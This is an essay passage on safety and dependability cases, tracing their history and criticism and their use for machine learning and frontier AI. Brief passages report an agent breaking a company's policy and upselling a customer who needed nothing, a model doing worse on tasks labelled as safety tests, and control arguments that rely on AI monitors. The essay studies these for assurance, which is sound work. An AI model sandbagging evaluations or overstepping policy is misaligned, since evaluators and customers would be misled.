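The committee proposed independent review to counter developers' bias. Wilkinson did the same in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, citing the British and Australian offshore oil industries, where regulators rigorously challenge each safety case. He had helped develop both regimes, so he was not a neutral judge. A participant in another mailing-list thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew capable assessors who worked mostly with safety cases, and the participant saw no systematic bias in their work, though this is only one person's impression.

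Independent review works only if the reviewers are good. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists dependence on regulatory culture among the published criticisms of safety cases. Wilkinson thought British and Australian regulators had, at least in the past, somewhat higher status and pay than American ones. If so, this is a problem for the committee, which was advising the US government.

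Committee member John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, a British safety-case specialist, later proposed Assurance 2.0, a way to deal with bias inside the case itself. Developers and reviewers write their doubts into the argument as "defeaters", next to the claims they threaten. In the Boston door case, a defeater might be that a full disk could stop the program before it inserts the block. The developers would then have to refute it with evidence, change the system or the argument, or record it as a remaining doubt and justify accepting it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that it considers possible problems so thoroughly that no new information would change the conclusion. Writing down defeaters makes it harder to ignore doubts that someone has raised, but it can't guarantee that anyone will think of the important ones.

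### A safety case that became paperwork

In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The military had outsourced the aircraft's safety case in 2004–05. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review of the accident, which appeared in 2009. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

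In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the case had produced a large amount of paper describing the aircraft as safe but had missed obvious risks. He blamed a culture of "paper safety" that had developed at the expense of real safety. He said the case's faults included excessive length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and a prior assumption that the aircraft was safe.

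The committee wanted developers to build the case along with the system and certifiers to examine the argument, which would have prevented some of these faults. But Haddon-Cave also complained of audits that looked only at process. An audited case can therefore be worthless if the auditors never check whether its argument is sound. He recommended that the military rename safety cases "Risk Cases" rather than abandon them, and he wanted the people writing them to concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety.

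### Detailed standards as an alternative

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, cites work by Alan Wassyng and colleagues for the view that there are better ways to spend effort on safety. On this view, regulators should write highly prescriptive standards for each field and have inspectors enforce them, as in civil engineering. The committee's criticism of process-based assurance does not fully answer this proposal, because a standard for a single kind of product could state the properties the product must have and the evidence needed to establish them.

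Leveson compared safety cases with the US Navy's approach to nuclear submarines. Wilkinson argued in reply that detailed rules suit submarines because one organisation runs a small number of similar designs, whereas offshore oil installations vary widely and their technology changes faster than regulators can write rules. This argument also applies to the Boston and Seattle machines, which are more like the oil installations because few hospitals have anything similar. Detailed standards look more promising for products that many companies make in much the same way. Regulators can also combine safety cases with detailed rules, as Britain and Australia do offshore.

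### Whether assurance cases work

The committee can also be criticised by its own standard, because it demanded evidence from developers but had little evidence that dependability cases make software more dependable. If software is "guilty until proven innocent", it is fair to ask for proof of the committee's method as well, even though data was scarce for the methods it criticised too.

Studies of accident rates have not provided that proof. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea figures did not support her. But the figures he cited begin in the late 1990s, several years after Britain introduced offshore safety cases, so they cannot show whether accidents fell as a result. He also quoted a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found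 good support for the view that safety cases had helped companies identify and control hazards. Views on whether they improved safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits and did not measure the effect on accidents.

Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, asked whether empirical evidence favoured goal-based or prescriptive regulation and reached no definite conclusion. Around 2021, Habli and colleagues called the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". Their judgement carries some weight because they work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method. The main study they found was a 2017 review by Rinehart and colleagues, based on published literature and interviews. Rinehart and colleagues identified seven claims about assurance cases, including that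 they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer an efficient route to certification. But the literature included very little systematic testing, and the interviewees were reporting their own experience. Habli and colleagues also dismissed published accounts of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

Attempts to calculate how much confidence a case deserves have a similar weakness. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, advocates of these techniques usually support them with an example that gives a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study.

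A direct test of safety cases would be hard to arrange because major accidents are rare, companies seldom publish their safety cases, and managers are unlikely to pay for two teams to assure the same system by different methods. Habli and colleagues pointed out that most other safety activities have not been shown to work either, so they thought it more useful to ask when and why safety cases do better than the alternatives. They proposed observing engineers at work and testing competing explanations. Safety cases may help mainly because writing them makes engineers understand their system better. That would fit Seater's experience in Boston, and it would mean that automating the work could remove some of the benefit.

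## From dependable software to machine learning and advanced AI

Developers train machine-learning software on examples instead of writing all its rules. Researchers now build assurance cases for such software, and many of their ideas resemble the 2007 committee's. The committee's documented influence is smaller than the resemblance suggests, and the clearest citations of its report come from its own members.

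Daniel Jackson, the committee's chair, and his co-authors cited the report in *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) as a sign of growing interest in dependability cases for software. The paper proposed a safety design for self-driving cars that depends on a small trusted base. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites the report for its use of "dependability" as an umbrella term, but credits assurance cases to Adelard, a British consultancy, and the University of York.

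The main works on safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, draw on British practice. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) presents the safety case as a method from six British industries. It cites Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod accident but not the 2007 report. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), both the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, rely on these two papers to define safety cases.

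The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. Its conference that November included *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which discusses lessons from critical systems such as aircraft flight control. Rushby was a member of the 2007 committee, but he had worked on assurance for so long that the paper is weak evidence of the report's own influence.

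Some of the resemblances are close. Buhl and colleagues want a safety case to show an outcome, that the system is safe enough, and they do not accept "the system was tested with state-of-the-art techniques" as a substitute. They also presume that a system is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. But they trace this approach to industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question rule-based assurance. The committee drew on the same tradition. Its report made similar arguments earlier, but there is little sign that the idea of frontier AI safety cases came from it.

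The National Academies, which included the National Research Council, published *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* in 2025. The report concludes that engineers who want to combine machine learning with safety engineering must stop judging an algorithm's performance in isolation. The 2007 committee also wanted developers to make claims about whole systems, but the shared publisher and similar conclusion do not establish that the earlier report influenced the later one.

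### Learned software often has no full specification

The committee's argument depends on showing that the software meets its specification, but much learned software has no specification to check it against. Jackson and colleagues pointed out that engineers use machine learning to interpret camera images because they can't write down concisely what the output should be for each input. A developer can state that a car must not hit pedestrians, but can't list every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian.

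Developers can still specify part of the behaviour. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, studied 456 recorded runs of an AI agent handling customer-service problems for a simulated telephone company. The benchmark's outcome check failed 231 of them. Huang also checked the runs against twenty rules from the company's policy and tested whether the agent had good reasons for its actions. Together with the benchmark's check, these methods flagged 407 runs. In 22 runs that the benchmark had scored as successes, the agent broke the policy by restoring a phone line whose contract had ended.

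Even the twenty rules left gaps. In one run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer that plenty was left, and then sold them another gigabyte for $2, all without breaking a rule. This is the same kind of failure as the Warsaw landing. The benchmark marked the run as a failure, but a dependability case would require the developer to have stated in advance that the agent must not sell people things they don't need.

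### Certified Control: a small trusted base for a self-driving car

The committee advised developers to keep whatever they can't verify out of the trusted base. That is difficult in a self-driving car. Engineers can add a simple monitor that blocks dangerous actions, but the monitor has to detect what is on the road. If it does this with a neural network, the network becomes part of the trusted base. If it uses a cruder method, it may brake for snowflakes or fail to brake for a motorcycle.

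Jackson and colleagues proposed that the car's main controller should do the difficult interpretation and then prove its conclusion to the monitor:

1. A laser scanner measures distances to objects ahead and signs each reading digitally, so that other components cannot fake it.
2. The main controller, which may use machine learning, interprets the readings and proposes an action, such as driving on.
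3. The controller selects readings that support this action and puts them in a "certificate".
4. The monitor checks the certificate against fixed rules. If the check fails, the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one, such as braking.

The monitor requires every selected reading to be at least the car's stopping distance away. It also requires the readings to cover the lane with no gap wider than some limit *d*, and sets a similar limit on vertical gaps. If an obstacle wider than *d* and taller than the vertical limit stood within the stopping distance, at least one of the selected laser beams would have hit it and returned a distance that was too short. A valid certificate therefore rules out such an obstacle. The controller can discard readings from snowflakes, but if it wrongly discards those from a fallen branch, it leaves too large a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

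The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti when the way was clear. When they altered the controller to ignore the cables, the monitor stopped the car.

The monitor had 32 lines of code, few enough for the researchers to prove it correct by hand. The controller had 2,162, of which 2,064 came from two general-purpose libraries and 98 were the researchers' own. Counting the libraries was reasonable because a conventional design would also depend on them being correct. But the controller used no machine learning, so the experiment did not test the design on the kind of software that motivated it. The researchers also built monitors for detecting lane markings from camera images, but had not verified them.

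Certified Control also proves less than a passenger might want. The monitor can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it may miss a thin pole. The experimental car did not authenticate its laser readings, although the researchers measured how long authentication would take and found it practical. A fault in the controller can stop the car on a clear road, which may itself be dangerous. The design only suits a controller that can give evidence for its decisions, which rules out some cars in which a single network turns sensor data directly into steering commands.

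In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) generalise the idea by urging engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". This approach is most promising where the AI can cause harm only through a few actions that simple software can check, such as a car's movements. There is no comparably simple check for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

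### What AI-written proofs would make cheaper

Writing proofs that software is correct takes people a lot of work. According to Jackson and colleagues, the verified operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took around 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. Developers could avoid most of that work if an AI system wrote the proof. They would not have to trust the AI, because a much simpler program can check each step. In Certified Control, likewise, a complicated program finds evidence and a simple one checks it.

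Developers would need less work for the part of a dependability case that shows the code meets its specification. If that part became easy enough, they could verify a larger trusted base than the committee expected. They would still have to establish that the specification, together with true assumptions about the world, gives people what they need.

In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) considers that step particularly hard because it requires knowledge of both the software and its surroundings, and people often leave what they know unstated. At a 2026 conference on software architecture, several research teams used AI to work out the design of existing programs from their code. The AI mostly recovered the modules and their connections but mostly missed the abstractions behind them. A related weakness is that a specification an AI infers from code alone may describe the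 program's mistakes as intended behaviour, and a proof that the program meets that specification would then confirm that it makes those mistakes.

A proof about code can also leave out the data that the code uses. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. According to Shaw, the company at first explained, in essence, that it had validated its code months earlier and released only data that night. This gap is especially wide in machine learning, because a network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. A proof that the surrounding program runs the network correctly would not show whether the network recognises a pedestrian.

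### Retraining, new tools and new conditions

The committee hoped that most of a dependability case would remain valid after each change to the software. Programmers can often show that an edit affects only certain modules. But retraining a neural network can change weights throughout it, so the developer has no obvious unchanged part to rely on.

For AI agents, changes other than retraining raise the same problem. Huang treats a new model, prompt or set of tools as a new deployment, and does not assume that evidence from the old one still applies. In the telephone study, he considered adding a gate that would block any attempt to restore a line with an ended contract. This would guarantee that the agent obeyed that rule, as long as every command went through the gate and the gate had the relevant records. But the agent might behave differently after being blocked, so the earlier results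 for the other nineteen rules would not carry over. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, takes the same position on material changes to a robot, its tasks or its configuration.

Developers can plan for some changes. A sample case by Buhl and colleagues includes a safety margin for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, and for some further training. Once changes exceed the margin, the developer must write a new case. The margin is a forecast, so the developer needs evidence for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that work on safety cases for AI alignment pays too little attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life.

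Even when a system stays the same, test results may not carry over to actual use, because the inputs may differ. Dong and Huang (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, therefore based their reliability estimates for learned classifiers partly on the "operational profile", a description of how often different inputs occur in use. Littlewood and Wright had required representative tests for the same reason.

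Huang's data show how little a clean record may establish. One rule applied in all 456 runs, and the agent never broke it. The runs covered only 114 tasks, with four attempts at each, and attempts at the same task tend to resemble one another. Huang therefore counted 114 independent tests. With 95 percent confidence, the highest violation rate consistent with that record is:

1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 2.6 percent

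Counting all 456 runs as independent would have given 0.66 percent, which is too low by a factor of about four. Even the higher figure applies only if real customers bring problems like those in the benchmark.

### A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Suppose a developer wants to release a frontier model and claims that it can't help anyone carry out a biological attack. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument. In the committee's terms, it has the following parts:

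- Requirement: nobody uses the model to cause a mass-casualty attack.
- Specification: the model cannot complete certain "proxy tasks", which testers choose as stand-ins for steps in an attack.
- Domain assumptions: an attacker would need the model to be capable of these tasks, and the developer's testers are about as good as real attackers at finding ways to misuse it.
- Evidence: the model fails the tasks, even after the developer trains it on demonstrations of how to do them.
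- Assumption behind the evidence: the testers drew out the model's full ability.

The developer must also decide how much risk is acceptable. In their sample case, Buhl and colleagues treat the risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Direct testing could never establish a probability that low, so the developer would have to rely heavily on the argument and its assumptions.

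A model may fail a test that it has the ability to pass, so Clymer and colleagues make the assumption about full ability an explicit premise. They consider training on demonstrations the best available check, since a model that still fails after this training probably can't do the task, at least by the methods demonstrated. But a model might do worse on tasks labelled as a safety test than on the same tasks presented as ordinary work.

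A tester who saw only the lower score would then underestimate the model, and the inability argument could fail even though every recorded result was accurate. To guard against this, the developer could present the same tasks in several ways and train the model to do them. The developer could also record any remaining doubt as a "defeater", as *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends.

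If the model has the ability, Clymer and colleagues expected developers to turn next to control arguments, which claim that restrictions around the model would stop it from causing a catastrophe. These resemble the committee's independence argument, because the developer tries to show that safety doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. But one of the proposed restrictions is to have a second AI model monitor the first. Unlike the 32-line monitor in Certified Control, this monitor would be a network that nobody can fully specify, and it would be part of the trusted base.

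### Outside review and accountability

The committee wanted someone independent of the developer to examine the evidence for an explicit claim. Buhl and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI, in which the developer writes the safety case, an outside party such as an auditor reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides. They add that developers and regulators still need to build the capacity to review such cases well. A company could also give outsiders access without giving them a safety case to examine.

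The committee would probably have welcomed a developer giving outside evaluators the same access as its own employees, since it wanted assessors to see how developers work as well as what they produce. The evaluators could use this access to check a claim about a model, but the access alone would not require the developer to state a claim or argue for it.

If the developer and the evaluators agreed on a narrower task, the value of the review would depend on the task. The evaluators might examine a claim, such as that the developer's monitoring would catch a certain kind of misbehaviour, or they might only observe how staff do their safety work.

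An audit of a company's internal controls would mainly examine process. It could help establish that the company tested the same model it released, but it would not show that the model is safe.

An auditor could move closer to the committee's approach by examining the company's safety framework, its general policy for managing risks from its models. Buhl and colleagues point out that, besides showing that it followed its framework, a company making a safety case must explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable, for example by justifying the level of model ability at which it requires extra safeguards. Clymer and colleagues also want reviewers to consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case, and auditors to keep checking after release whether a case still holds, with the power to revoke a certificate if it doesn't.

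The committee's demand for accountability is harder to meet through access and audits. An outside assessor may find that a company's claim is false, but someone still has to decide what the company owes the people it harmed.
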